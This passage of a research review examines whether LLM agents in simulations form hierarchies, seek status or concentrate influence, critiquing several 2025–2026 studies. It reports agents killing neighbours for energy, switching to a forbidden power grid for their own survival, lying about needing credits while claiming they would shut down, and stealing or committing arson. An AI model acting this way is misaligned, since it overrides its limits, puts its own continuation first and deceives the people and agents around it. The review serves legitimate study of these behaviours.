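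That breakdown also shows that the higher-ranked agent's advantage appeared early and then held steady or shrank slightly. Between turns 5 and 15, the persuasion gap for Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 5.9 to 5.1 points, and the compliance gap for Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 2.0. If expectations confirmed themselves during the conversation, the advantage should have grown, though fifteen turns on a single topic may be too few for that to happen.

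The researchers also tried to remove the effects by describing the bias in the prompt and asking the models to avoid it. GPT-5's compliance fell to 0.2 per cent with lower-ranked requesters and 0.3 per cent with higher-ranked ones, and persuasion fell below 2 per cent for both ranks. The instruction made GPT-5 treat the ranks alike, but it also made the model refuse nearly every request and almost never change its mind, which would be a serious drawback for agents that are supposed to learn from each other. Llama 3.1 8B changed much less and kept a persuasion gap of 4.9 points between ranks.

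### Do titles change the follower or the holder?

In Barkett's mixed pairs, a senior title made GPT-4.1-nano defer less, while a junior title had no effect on GPT-3.5-turbo. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) propose in *Belief in Authority* that titles generally work this way. They suggest that agents with titles hold their position while agents without them are flexible, so the group moves towards the titled agent's position even if the title itself has little effect on the other agents.

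In one experiment, agents discussed for 12 turns which of two pieces of writing was better, a question with no definite answer. The first speaker was always a "General Public" agent. The second had one of nine titles: three based on formal position (such as judge), three on personal respect (such as mentor) and three on knowledge (such as specialist). The researchers recorded the titled agent's choice after its first turn and tracked how often the first speaker's choice matched it. With GPT-4o, on a set of 80 comparisons, agreement had risen by the fourth turn about 8 points for titles based on respect or knowledge and about 2 points for those based on formal position.

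Discussion alone can raise agreement, though Choi and colleagues call any such rise authority bias. In a second experiment, they recorded conversations between two untitled agents and then changed only the second agent's label. When the second agent had no title, agreement on the same set rose from 91 to 99 per cent by the fourth turn, about as much as it had with the most influential titles.

The relabelled conversations do support the idea about title holders, since giving an agent a title changed its own choices. Before the discussion could change the first speaker's mind, an untitled GPT-4o partner agreed with that speaker 91 per cent of the time. With a title, the partner agreed at most 74 per cent of the time, although the words attributed to it were exactly the same.

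In the free discussions, GPT-4o agents with titles gave both texts the same score in 12 to 45 per cent of cases, so some of their apparent independence could be indecision. DeepSeek R1 rarely gave ties. Its rate of first agreement fell less on the same 80 comparisons, from 94 per cent to between 80 and 88 per cent, and did not fall consistently on a second set of 60. The evidence that titles make their holders stubborn is suggestive, and it is stronger for OpenAI's models than for DeepSeek's.

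Stubbornness can't be the whole explanation, because *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found a bias towards authority in single models, which had no stubborn partner to give in to. The study gave models scientific, legal and medical problems and varied the expertise of a person endorsing an answer across four levels. The models were biased even though the problems had fixed answers, and they performed better when the researchers steered them away from the bias. Deference can therefore make answers worse. Barkett's experiment could not detect this effect because it did not score the final ratings for accuracy.

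To measure how much of a title's effect comes from the agents who follow the advice, an experimenter has to keep the titled agent's advice constant. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a design that does this. Five agents handle a medical case in turn, and the third always makes the same biased recommendation. In one version, the last two agents also read about the third agent's experience, along with a reminder that authorities may be wrong. Because the recommendation is fixed, any difference in final decisions between versions must come from how the later agents treat the third agent's standing.

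### From assigned titles to ranks that agents create

In all of these experiments, the designers assigned the ranks. An agent with a junior title could still ignore its partner, whereas the program in *Artificial Leviathan* makes subordinates obey. Deference to a title is therefore better evidence of how the model itself behaves. But no agent earned its title, gave one to another agent or could lose one, so the experiments show that models use a rank order supplied by a prompt but can't show whether a group without titles would form one.

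Expectation states theory describes how that could happen. When equals have to reach a decision, they sometimes disagree, and someone gives way. According to Berger and colleagues, settling such disagreements creates lasting expectations about who is likely to be right. An early concession over a film review could then make the next concession more likely, as an early defeat in a fight does.

Barkett's identical pairs with equal titles don't rule out a rank order within each pair. The two models deferred at almost the same rate, 43 and 44 per cent, but those figures are averages over hundreds of separate pairs. If one member came to lead in every pair, the averages would still be equal as long as the leader was the first model in half the pairs and the second in the other half. To find such a rank order, an experimenter would need to have the same two agents judge many reviews together, with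 a record of who had given way before, and then compare the two members within each pair.

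## Whether agents compete for status and resources without being told to

Agents that defer to a partner's credentials may not seek rank for themselves. *Artificial Leviathan* can't show whether agents seek rank without being told to either, because its agents are told in the prompt that they enjoy glory. Three other simulations specify less about the agents' motives, though how much they specify varies greatly.

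### Three explanations for one behaviour

Suppose a simulation lets agents give up one unit of food a day to move up a numbered list, and one agent does so every day until it reaches the top. The agent may be seeking rank for its own sake, or for something rank brings, such as an extra ration for first place. Or the model may be continuing a pattern from human writing, since in most writing about ranked lists people try to climb them. "Seeking" here means only that the agent keeps making choices that lead towards something, even when it has to give something up, not that the agent feels a desire.

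Two changes to the simulation would separate these explanations. The experimenter could remove the food that comes with first place, or keep every rule and payoff but describe the list's order clearly without suggesting a contest.

| What the agent is doing | If first place brings no food | If the wording is neutral but the payoffs stay |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking rank for itself | Keeps paying | Keeps paying |
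| Seeking the extra ration | Stops paying | Keeps paying |
| Continuing a familiar story | Keeps paying while the list still reads like a contest | Stops paying |

The explanations can overlap. A model trained on many stories about ambitious people might learn to seek rank even in settings very unlike those in the stories. Such an agent would still give up resources for rank when the wording was neutral, and its behaviour would count as seeking rank for its own sake, even though the habit came from the stories.

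### Killing for energy without a stated goal

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents that compete for resources. Moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1, and producing offspring uses 150. An agent gains 50 units from a square with an energy source and dies if it runs out of energy. It can give energy to a nearby agent, or kill that agent and take its energy.

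The prompt contains no persona, goal or instruction to survive, but it includes the option to "attack and kill" other agents "to get their energy", and the reply form for every turn has a line for naming a target. Milder wordings, such as "attack" alone, produced similar behaviour in preliminary trials.

In runs with energy sources on the grid and up to 60 agents, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked other agents. GPT-4o attacked occasionally and shared often. Masumori and Ikegami then created extreme scarcity by putting two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour at the start would roughly double that. They also ran a version that added one sentence to the prompt, "You are a player in a simulation game."

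A separate experiment tested whether an agent would risk its survival to complete a task. The prompt told a single agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was safe in some trials and in others led through a poison area that, according to the prompt, would soon kill the agent. All figures are percentages of trials.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked after the "game" sentence | Followed the task on a safe route | Followed the task through poison |
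|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

The paper's percentages and spreads fit six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time.

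Scarcity seems to have made GPT-4o more violent, but the two settings also differed in crowding and starting energy. Five other models never attacked, even under scarcity. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their table doesn't support this, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are among the five that never attacked.

They also suggest that GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" version shows that its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct. The familiar-story explanation fits at least as well. The extra sentence doesn't change the energy rules, so an agent that simply seeks energy should attack as often as before. A model continuing a story about two starving strangers could easily behave differently once the characters become players in a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence, so the wording may matter only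 for some models.

The models that attacked a neighbour were also not always the ones that avoided the poison, although a single survival instinct would make the same models do both. GPT-4o did both and GPT-4.1 did neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked but always walked into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave away energy it needed.

Avoiding the poison may not have conflicted with the task. Models that always followed the instruction got about half as far north through the poison as they did on the safe route. If they died on the way, an agent that held back could not have reached the treasure anyway.

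Whatever explains the attacks, the agents were competing for energy, not rank. An attack kills its target, so it can't produce a subordinate. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a similar competition among four agents that needed electrical power. Once their shared battery was empty, all four switched in the same turn to a grid they were forbidden to use, and none gained status over the others. One gave its own survival as the reason for switching and called the step ethically questionable.

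### How a handbag becomes a status symbol

*A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (2026), by Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, based mainly at Google DeepMind, tries to explain why some goods bring prestige and others don't. According to costly signalling theory, an expensive object impresses people because someone poor could not afford it. The theory doesn't explain why a group settles on one expensive object and not another, or why cheap markers such as slang and team colours also signal status.

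Cross and colleagues propose that goods gain prestige through observation and imitation. Someone buys a handbag, an acquaintance sees it and pays a compliment, and both remember the moment. The next time either of them goes shopping, the memory makes a similar purchase seem more like something that people of their kind do. Each purchase that others see can lead to more purchases. The predicted effect is

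p(aₛ | c, mₛ) > p(aₛ | c)

where aₛ is an action that signals status, c is the context, and mₛ is the agent's memories of seeing such signals from others.

To test this, the researchers used Concordia, an open-source framework for simulating social life with language models. They gave each of 50 agents a detailed persona as a Los Angeles resident, one cheap item of clothing, and an amount of cash that ranged from about $500 to over $100,000. All the agents ran on Google's Gemma 3 27B. For five days they bid for food, gadgets, clothes and accessories in a market.

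In the social version, each agent also went on a first date with a new partner every day. Before each 80-turn conversation, the agent read a description of one thing its partner was wearing, such as a Rolex watch. In the other version, the agents only traded. Here are the shares of all purchases and bids that went to status goods, from ten runs of each version.

| Version | Purchases | Bids |
|---|---|---|
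| Trading only | 21% | 12% |
| Trading and dates | 35% | 31% |
| Trading and dates, prices unable to rise | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, trading only | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, trading and dates | 29% | 33% |

Dates clearly increased demand for status goods, since a version with daily events but no dates gave results similar to trading alone. It is less clear that seeing other people's possessions caused the increase, because the dates also gave agents an occasion to dress for and a long conversation. Isolating the effect of visibility would require keeping the dates and leaving out the descriptions of clothing.

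The version with fixed prices tests whether rising prices made goods attractive. Demand was even higher in this version, so rising prices can't have been the main attraction. Cross and colleagues also treat the result as evidence against costly signalling, but luxury goods still cost more than ordinary ones at the starting prices, so owning them could still signal wealth. Fixing the prices also made luxury goods easier to afford, which would raise purchases under almost any theory.

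The paper also reports a Veblen effect, in which demand rises with price. For a collectible Labubu doll, a 1 per cent higher price went with an estimated 1.45 per cent more demand. For mid- and high-quality clothing and accessories as a whole, demand fell by 6.6 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in price. Cross and colleagues recognise that the doll may have become more popular over the five days, pushing up its price.

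The invented brands show that the agents weren't relying entirely on the fame of names like Chanel. But the replacements, which included a "Serrurier Juliette Handbag" and an "Auric Meridian Watch", had luxury prices and similar advertising, so a model could recognise them as luxury goods without having read about the brands.

On day 6 of a longer version, the researchers added influencer agents prompted to dismiss mainstream luxury as inauthentic and to praise either "hipster" or "streetwear" goods. In one run with hipster influencers, a vintage film camera drew 54 bids on day 10, far more than any other item, and its price reached between $3,150 and $6,100. Hipster goods attracted little interest when the influencers promoted streetwear. The Chanel handbag kept a high price in both cases, so the influencers created new status symbols without destroying the old one. A few agents can therefore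 change what a group values, but the researchers chose these influencers and told them what to promote, so the result doesn't show that agents seek influence.

No prompt instructed the ordinary agents to seek status, but the prompts steered them toward conventional behaviour. Before each decision, the model had to describe what a person like the agent would do in such a situation. Asking this about a persona on a first date is close to asking for a familiar human story.

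The agents spent money on goods that brought them no food or income, which counts against the idea that they wanted only the resources that rank brings. It is harder to tell whether they wanted rank or were imitating each other. Dates also changed choices that have little to do with rank. Agents from Los Angeles picked green more often for the banner of a social media profile and ordered more black coffee. In another test, the share who reposted a political video rose from 29 to 42 per cent. Since the same process spreads banner colours, a rise in luxury purchases is weak evidence of a drive for status. The rise better fits the paper's own theory that agents copy what seems normal for people like them.

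### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. All five towns had the same rules, starting resources and ten roles. The researchers work for Emergence AI, the company that built the platform.

Agents lose energy constantly and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. Agents can earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agent deserves a grant, so a good reputation brings resources. They can also steal credits, punch each other or set buildings on fire. A proposal can change the town's constitution or even delete an agent, and it passes if at least 70 per cent of all agents support it.

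The prompt forbids theft and violence, but it also gives agents a reason to seek status. Every agent sees its current levels of energy and "Influence", and can restore its Influence by writing blogs, getting proposals accepted, or performing acts that "assert social dominance". The examples of such acts include punching and intimidating others, though a reminder that violence is criminal follows them. Some role instructions go further and tell the resource strategist to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals", and the conflict mediator to use physical confrontations to create real stakes.

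Each row below comes from one representative run. Crimes are punches, thefts and arson. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in credits among the survivors, from 0 (all equal) towards 1 (one agent has everything).

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes per 100 actions | Voting | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | Moderate turnout, 55–85% in favour | 0.51 |
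| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | Few proposals, high approval | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | No votes | – |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4 | Highest turnout, approval near 55% | 0.59 |

The mixed town's crime rate is an estimate based on the paper's counts and its rates for each model. The reported crime figures also call for some caution because they are inconsistent. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's web account of the study, gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper gives 237. The paper also gives two different counts, 28 and 56, for the acts of arson by one agent. These discrepancies are too small to affect the contrast between the Claude town, which had no crimes, and the Gemini town, which had hundreds.

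#### What the model changed

Flora, the resource strategist, has instructions to propose taxes and to make inaction expensive, and followed them very differently in different towns. In the Claude town, Flora used the town hall to propose a tax on inactive agents, and the others passed it on the first day. In the Grok town, Flora threatened another agent over "stagnant pitches" and "tax evaders" and then stole its credits.

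The conflict mediator in the Grok town also stayed close to its prompt, which calls complacency "the enemy". Within hours of the start, it punched another agent and announced that it would "punch the complacency out". Much of the violence may therefore have been role-play that the designers invited, although the Claude agents had the same prompt and never punched anyone.

Agents that avoid violence may still deceive others for resources. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious messages against transfer records and found 18 in the Claude town in which agents falsely claimed to need credits. Typically, the sender said it had none left and would shut down, when it had credits to spare. No other town had as many such messages, though several of the 18 were the same lie sent to different neighbours, and the Grok town lasted only about four days.

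The Claude town's 98 per cent approval rate may exaggerate how much its agents conformed, because of how the voting works. The proposer counts as a supporter, and a proposal passes automatically as soon as six others vote for it, so agents who would have voted against it later are never counted. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal is consistent with many votes ending this way.

All agents started with the same number of credits, so inequality grew in every town that survived, including the one without theft. The mixed town had the highest Gini coefficient, 0.59, but only three survivors. The maximum for three agents is 0.67 on the standard formula, and a value of 0.59 means that one of them held about nine tenths of their credits. The paper doesn't link that wealth to command over the other two.

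#### Alliances in the mixed town

Akkil and colleagues report no takeover in the mixed town. The closest thing to a hostile alliance was between Flora and Mira, two Gemini agents that together committed 91 per cent of the recorded crimes. ThePrint reports that the two had named each other as romantic partners and set fire to the town hall, a pier and an office tower. Despite the damage, the other agents didn't start to obey them. According to Emergence AI, Mira later cast the deciding vote for its own removal from the town.

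Emergence World's rules made a takeover difficult. An agent could steal and burn things throughout the town, but it could not force anyone to submit, and it still needed the votes of most of the others to change a rule. *Artificial Leviathan* has a mechanism that turns a concession into lasting obedience, but Emergence World does not. The absence of a ruler is therefore little evidence of whether the agents would have accepted or sought one.

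Agents tried to buy support more often than they succeeded. Agents in the Grok town alone made about 25 explicit offers to trade something for a vote. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues found no completed bribes and could confirm only two such deals, in one of which the recipient returned the money.

Akkil and colleagues also describe a more peaceful partnership between two agents running on Claude, Lovely and Kade. Lovely published a statistical analysis that cited Kade's earlier work. Kade also committed the only three offences by Claude agents in any town. After Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent adopts the norms of those around it. The offences look more like retaliation, because there were only three out of 4,122 actions and all of them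 were against Flora.

The researchers also suggest that being with other models restrained the Grok agents in the mixed town, where their offence rate was 0.4 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent in the Grok town. But only three of the mixed town's ten roles used Grok, and they did not include the resource strategist or the conflict mediator, which were violent from the first day in the Grok town. The researchers would need to compare the same roles in both towns to separate the effect of the other models from the effect of the role. They also interpret the levelling off of crime in the mixed town as possible restraint, but according to the company, it happened when seven of the ten agents died.

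The most serious limitation is the number of runs. The company ran each town several times and reports that the general pattern held, but it publishes detailed results for only one run per town. The ten agents in a town are not independent tests of a model, because a single punch can start a chain of retaliation. Akkil and colleagues decline to rank the models on this evidence. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

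### A disposition in the model or a demand in the setting

The argument that models are disposed to compete rests on differences in how they behave under the same prompt. GPT-4o attacked a starving neighbour, for example, and GPT-4.1 did not. The wording and the rules cannot explain that difference, and it is hard to see how they could explain why one town had no crimes and another had hundreds, so something in the models' training must matter.

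These differences, however, concern what an agent will do to get something, such as whether it will kill, steal or lie. They are much weaker evidence of whether it wants rank. When agents did pursue status, the setting usually gave them a reason to, such as an "Influence" level to maintain or a date to impress.

Other simulations more openly give agents a motive to compete. *Human Values Matter* (2026) assigned some agents power as a value. One of these agents looked for neighbours with little cash so that it could attack them. In another case, it invited a neighbour to join an attack on a third agent and then attacked the neighbour. In the village simulation by Ji and colleagues, the planning prompt describes each agent as "strategic", lists its allies and adversaries, and has it choose which agents to "target or engage". An agent that makes enemies in this simulation is therefore partly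 following its prompt.

Competition for status may come from both the prompt and the model's own disposition, because a prompt can only draw out behaviour that the model is able to produce. A model may be disposed to compete for status when its situation resembles one in which people would, which is a weaker claim than that it seeks status wherever it can. Such a disposition would matter in practice, because deployed agents also have roles, rivals and limited budgets.

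The weaker of the two claims is better supported so far. Some models readily take resources by force when a prompt allows force and makes energy scarce, and at least one model buys more status goods after social contact. None of the three main studies offered agents a rank that brought no benefits and wasn't presented as part of a human story.

Researchers could start by running each Emergence World town ten times with the "Influence" level and ten times without it. If agents that no longer needed influence still gave up credits to gain it, that would greatly strengthen the case that they are disposed to seek status. If they instead earned energy and ignored their standing, the designers' prompt would account for most of the competition.

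## How influence concentrates among agents that cooperate

Agents can gain influence over one another without fighting, holding a title or seeking status. When agents share a task, each decides whose work to build on. If they tend to choose work that others have already chosen, a few agents may end up shaping most of the result. This is a hierarchy only if the same agents remain the most influential over time, which is harder to show than unequal influence at a single moment.

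### How attention attracts attention

Preferential attachment is the tendency of things that already have many connections to gain new ones faster. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, apply the idea to the claims that agents make while working together. A claim is any intermediate result, such as a proposed bug fix or a criticism of one. Agents can revise a claim, contradict it, merge it with others or delegate work that follows from it. The chance that an agent builds on claim i is

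P(i) = xᵢ^β / Σ xⱼ^β

where xᵢ is the number of times agents have already acted on claim i, and β sets how strongly past activity attracts more. At β = 0, past activity makes no difference. At β = 1, a claim with twice the activity is twice as likely to attract the next agent.

Suppose claims A and B are equally good, and agents have acted once on each. The next agent is equally likely to choose either. If it chooses A and β is 1, the agent after that has a 67 per cent chance of choosing A, and if it does, the chance rises to 75 per cent for the following agent. A's lead, which arose by chance, affects every later agent's choice.

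Venkatesh and Cui measured a much weaker pull. They estimate β at 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini, the small OpenAI model they used for their main results. The table shows the chance that the next agent picks A.

| Past actions on A and B | β = 0.16 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 53% | 67% |
| 10 and 1 | 59% | 91% |
| 100 and 1 | 68% | 99% |

The difference is even greater in the long run. If A leads by 10 to 1 and agents then take 100 more actions, the typical result with β = 1 is about 101 to 10, and A keeps its 91 per cent share. With β = 0.16, the result is about 62 to 49. A's lead grows from 9 actions to 13, but its share falls to 56 per cent. At any β below 1, the shares of a fixed set of claims move towards equality over time.

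Preferential attachment of the measured strength therefore can't create a lasting elite by itself. Age may add to its effect, since early claims have more time to collect activity. Venkatesh and Cui also report that preferential attachment strengthens as groups grow, so a single estimate of 0.16 may understate it in the largest groups.

### Groups of 8 to 512 agents

Venkatesh and Cui ran their groups on about 400 tasks in question answering, reasoning, coding and planning, and gave larger groups more work. All the agents in a group had the same model, tools and basic prompt. The prompt told them to correct one another's errors and build on useful reasoning, but not to lead or defer. About 98,000 runs produced more than 1.5 million coordination events, such as revisions and merges.

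To measure influence, the researchers grouped each starting claim with all the claims that descended from it, and calculated what share of them the most productive tenth of agents wrote. The last column gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

| Agents in the group | Share of claims from the top tenth | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 0.20 |
| 32 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 128 | 23% | 0.31 |
| 512 | 29% | 0.39 |

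In the largest groups, the top tenth of agents wrote nearly three times an equal share. This is an excess of 19 percentage points, although the figure in the paper's text is 24.

The measure counts the claims agents write, not whether others follow them, so the "intellectual elites" in the paper's title are the agents that write the most. If an agent makes one claim and ten other agents each revise it, the first agent has shaped the whole discussion but written only one of the eleven claims. An agent that keeps revising its own work would score much higher, even if everyone ignored it.

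Venkatesh and Cui also compare these shares with perfect equality, although chance alone would produce some inequality. If claims were distributed at random among 512 agents, with an average of two each, the top tenth would write about 24 per cent of them and the Gini coefficient would be 0.39, the same as the reported value. With an average of 20 claims each, the top tenth would write only about 14 per cent. The top tenth's share could therefore rise with group size because elites strengthen, or just because each agent in a large group makes fewer claims.

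The evidence for preferential attachment itself is better, because the researchers compared agents' behavior with a baseline in which past activity made no difference. Agents returned to active claims more often than this baseline predicts. Models with a higher β also had more concentrated groups (correlation 0.97). But that correlation is based on only four models, and the ones with a higher β also solved more tasks, so a broader difference in ability could explain both the higher β and the concentration.

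#### Flat and imposed networks

The researchers varied which agents could communicate with each other. In a fully connected network, every agent can reach every other, so all positions are equivalent. A chain links each agent only to its neighbours, a star puts one agent at the centre, and a hierarchical network arranges agents in layers. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over group sizes.

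| Network | Share from the top tenth | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 32% | 48% |
| Chain | 17% | 43% |
| Star | 32% | 47% |
| Hierarchical | 21% | 53% |

The fully connected groups are the best evidence that concentration can emerge, because their agents had the same model, the same prompt and equivalent positions. Work was as concentrated in these groups as in the star, where the designers had chosen the centre. A likely reason is that everyone in a fully connected group can find the same popular claim, whereas a claim in a chain has to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

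Work was less concentrated in the layered groups, which had an imposed hierarchy, than in the flat, fully connected ones, and the layered groups solved the most tasks. The researchers don't give a separate figure for how concentrated work was in trees, another imposed structure, but they found weaker preferential attachment in trees and chains than in stars and fully connected groups. Another of their networks sent agents to peers with a high reputation, so its design favored agents that had already succeeded.

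None of these results shows that a leader would keep its position. Each run lasted 20 steps, and the agents carried no memory between runs, so an agent that dominated one run started the next with no advantage.

#### Making agents combine their work

Large discussions often failed because agents kept opening new lines of work without combining the old ones. Merges, which combine lines of work, made up 19 per cent of events in a typical discussion but only 8 per cent in the largest 1 per cent of discussions. Among the runs with the most activity, 68 per cent failed.

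Venkatesh and Cui tested a remedy called Deficit-Triggered Integration. A program follows each discussion and calculates

deficit = a × t^b − M

where t is the number of events since the last intervention, M is the number of merges, and a and b come from earlier runs. The first term estimates how much unresolved disagreement has built up. When the deficit exceeds a threshold, the program pauses new work, has the model combine the open branches into one claim, and sends that claim to the agents as their new starting point.

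Success rose by 2 per cent for question answering in a chain and by 12 per cent for planning in densely connected groups. These gains are relative, so with a success rate near one half, the larger is about 6 percentage points. The remedy also reduced the top agents' share of the work. But it changed both how often agents merged claims and who did the work, so the gain doesn't show that a dominant minority had caused the failures.

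### Agents whose proposals others follow

Ji and colleagues measured something closer to influence in CAREB-MAS, their simulated village of two clans and six unaligned agents. The agents produce three goods over 30 rounds. In each round, they form communities based on how close they feel to one another, make speeches and propose how to divide the work. Each agent can propose a plan for itself and up to three others. After each agent chooses its own work, the community pools the output and shares it according to members' preferences.

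In one condition, all agents were equally skilled at producing all three goods. In the other, each clan was best at a different good and the unaligned agents were best at the third. The researchers ran each condition five times on DeepSeek-V3.

An agent's decision authority depends on how closely others' final choices match its proposals. Suppose agent 4 proposes that agent 9 spend 60 per cent of its time on the first good and 20 per cent on each of the others, and agent 9 decides on 50, 30 and 20. The squared distance between the two plans is

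0.1² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.02

The authority score falls from near 1 at small distances to near 0 at large ones. Proposals that an agent makes to itself don't count, and an agent that proposes nothing to others scores 0.

Authority went to the agents that proposed most often. An agent one standard deviation above average in number of proposals was about 0.8 standard deviations above average in authority, whether the agents' skills were equal or complementary. Adding proposals to the statistical model raised the share of variation in authority it explained from about 10 to about 70 per cent. An agent's wealth and the complexity of its speeches made no clear difference.

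The scoring rule creates part of this link, because agents that propose nothing to others automatically score 0. A close match also doesn't prove that a proposal changed anyone's mind. The agents quickly settled into specialised jobs. After that, a proposal that a habitual farmer should farm would match the farmer's choice even if the farmer ignored it. The researchers could separate influence from good prediction by withholding some proposals from their targets and checking whether the targets' choices still matched the proposals.

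When skills were equal, clan members who scored higher on closeness to their community had more authority, but this advantage disappeared once Ji and colleagues accounted for how often agents made proposals. They interpret closeness as the recognition an agent receives, although their formula averages the scores the agent gives to others. The clan effect did not appear when skills were complementary, and it was weak or absent in a separate comparison of three models.

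Agents that changed their own work to suit the community gained no additional authority from doing so when skills were equal, and only a little when skills were complementary. The agents that make cooperation work may therefore not be the ones that direct it. Ji and colleagues call this the "Atlas paradox", after the mythical figure who holds up the sky but doesn't rule it.

Authority remained unequal throughout the 30 rounds, but in the paper's regressions an agent's past authority did not significantly predict its present authority, even before the researchers accounted for proposals. The village may always have had influential agents without the same agents staying influential for long. This casts doubt on the paper's description of the resulting authority as durable.

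Much of the influence in this village also depended on design choices that made agents pay attention to one another. Each agent had modules for its emotional reactions, moral judgements and feelings of closeness to others. When the researchers removed all three, average authority fell by 70 per cent with DeepSeek-V3 and by 39 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With DeepSeek-V3, the share of proposals that agents addressed to themselves rose from 56 to 86 per cent.

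### Roles that agents choose for themselves

Cooperating agents can also divide work without forming a stable ranking. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran more than 25,000 tasks with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The main comparison varied who chose the agents' roles. Another model graded the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1. These are the scores for eight GPT-4.1-mini agents on difficult tasks.

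| Arrangement | How agents get their roles | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent chooses after reading the finished work of those before it | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent chooses after all have announced their intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents choose at once, with a record of roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Self-chosen roles worked best when agents took turns in a fixed order. With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, this arrangement beat the coordinator by 14 per cent. In the smaller test, it beat the shared arrangement by 44 per cent. Agents that took turns could see what was missing, while agents that all chose at once often duplicated one another's roles.

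In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5 per cent better without assigned roles than with fixed ones, but the open model GLM-5 did 9.6 per cent worse. Dochkina concludes that only sufficiently capable models benefit from organising themselves. But GLM-5 did 12 per cent better in the sequential arrangement than under a coordinator, so whether a model benefits from choosing its own role seems to depend on the information available when it chooses.

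Venkatesh and Cui found the opposite for similar structures, with chains solving slightly fewer tasks than stars. This may be because Dochkina's agents read the work of everyone before them, while agents in a chain hear mainly from their neighbours. A fixed order may help only if it also gives agents more information.

Dochkina describes the resulting structures as shallow hierarchies. Their depth, meaning the longest chain of agents in which each depends on another's work, rose only from 1 to 2 as groups grew from 4 to 64 agents. This kind of hierarchy differs from one based on command, because an editor who has to wait for a writer's draft depends on the writer but doesn't have to obey them.

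Deeper chains were not clearly better. From the easiest tasks to the hardest, average depth rose from 1.22 to 1.56 and quality fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Task difficulty probably explains both changes. The improvement in the main comparison came from the order in which agents worked and what they could read, and Dochkina did not test whether depth contributed.

The agents didn't keep their positions. Eight agents invented 5,006 different role names during the experiments, generally choosing new roles for each task. When Dochkina removed a well-connected agent from a group of 32, quality recovered within one round, so the group could quickly do without any leader it had.

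In groups of 256, about 45 per cent of the agents did nothing because they judged they had little to add. If the others had shared the work equally, the busiest tenth of the whole group would still have done 18 per cent of it. Unequal contributions can therefore be an efficient way to avoid redundant work, and don't necessarily mean that some agents dominate.

### Influence in large social networks of agents

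*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on a much larger scale. It covers the first 12 days of Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion forum for AI agents, from 28 January to 8 February 2026. The data include 15,083 active accounts, 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments.

Attention was far more concentrated than activity. The Gini coefficient was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. A forum would also have a coefficient of 0.992 if 0.8 per cent of its accounts shared all the upvotes equally and the rest had none. Only about 1 per cent of the commenting relationships went both ways, so the typical popular account seldom commented back.

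Accounts that joined early collected more upvotes, which Price and colleagues interpret as a sign that the rich get richer. But the comparison does not correct for how long each account had been active. An account active for twelve days would usually collect more upvotes than one active for two, even if having upvotes did not attract more of them. A fairer test would be whether, among accounts of the same age, those with more upvotes on the third day gained upvotes faster afterwards.

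Other studies of Moltbook also found concentration, using different measures. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.839 for activity and finds 85 per cent of posts in the ten largest communities. According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), a small subset of agents started an exceptionally large number of interactions. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) identifies a densely connected core of 140 agents.

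That last study also found only a weak correlation (0.21) between how many agents contacted a given agent and how many that agent contacted. The most active agents were therefore often not the ones that others contacted most. If the same is true of groups working on tasks, counting each agent's claims, as Venkatesh and Cui do, is a poor way to find the influential agents.

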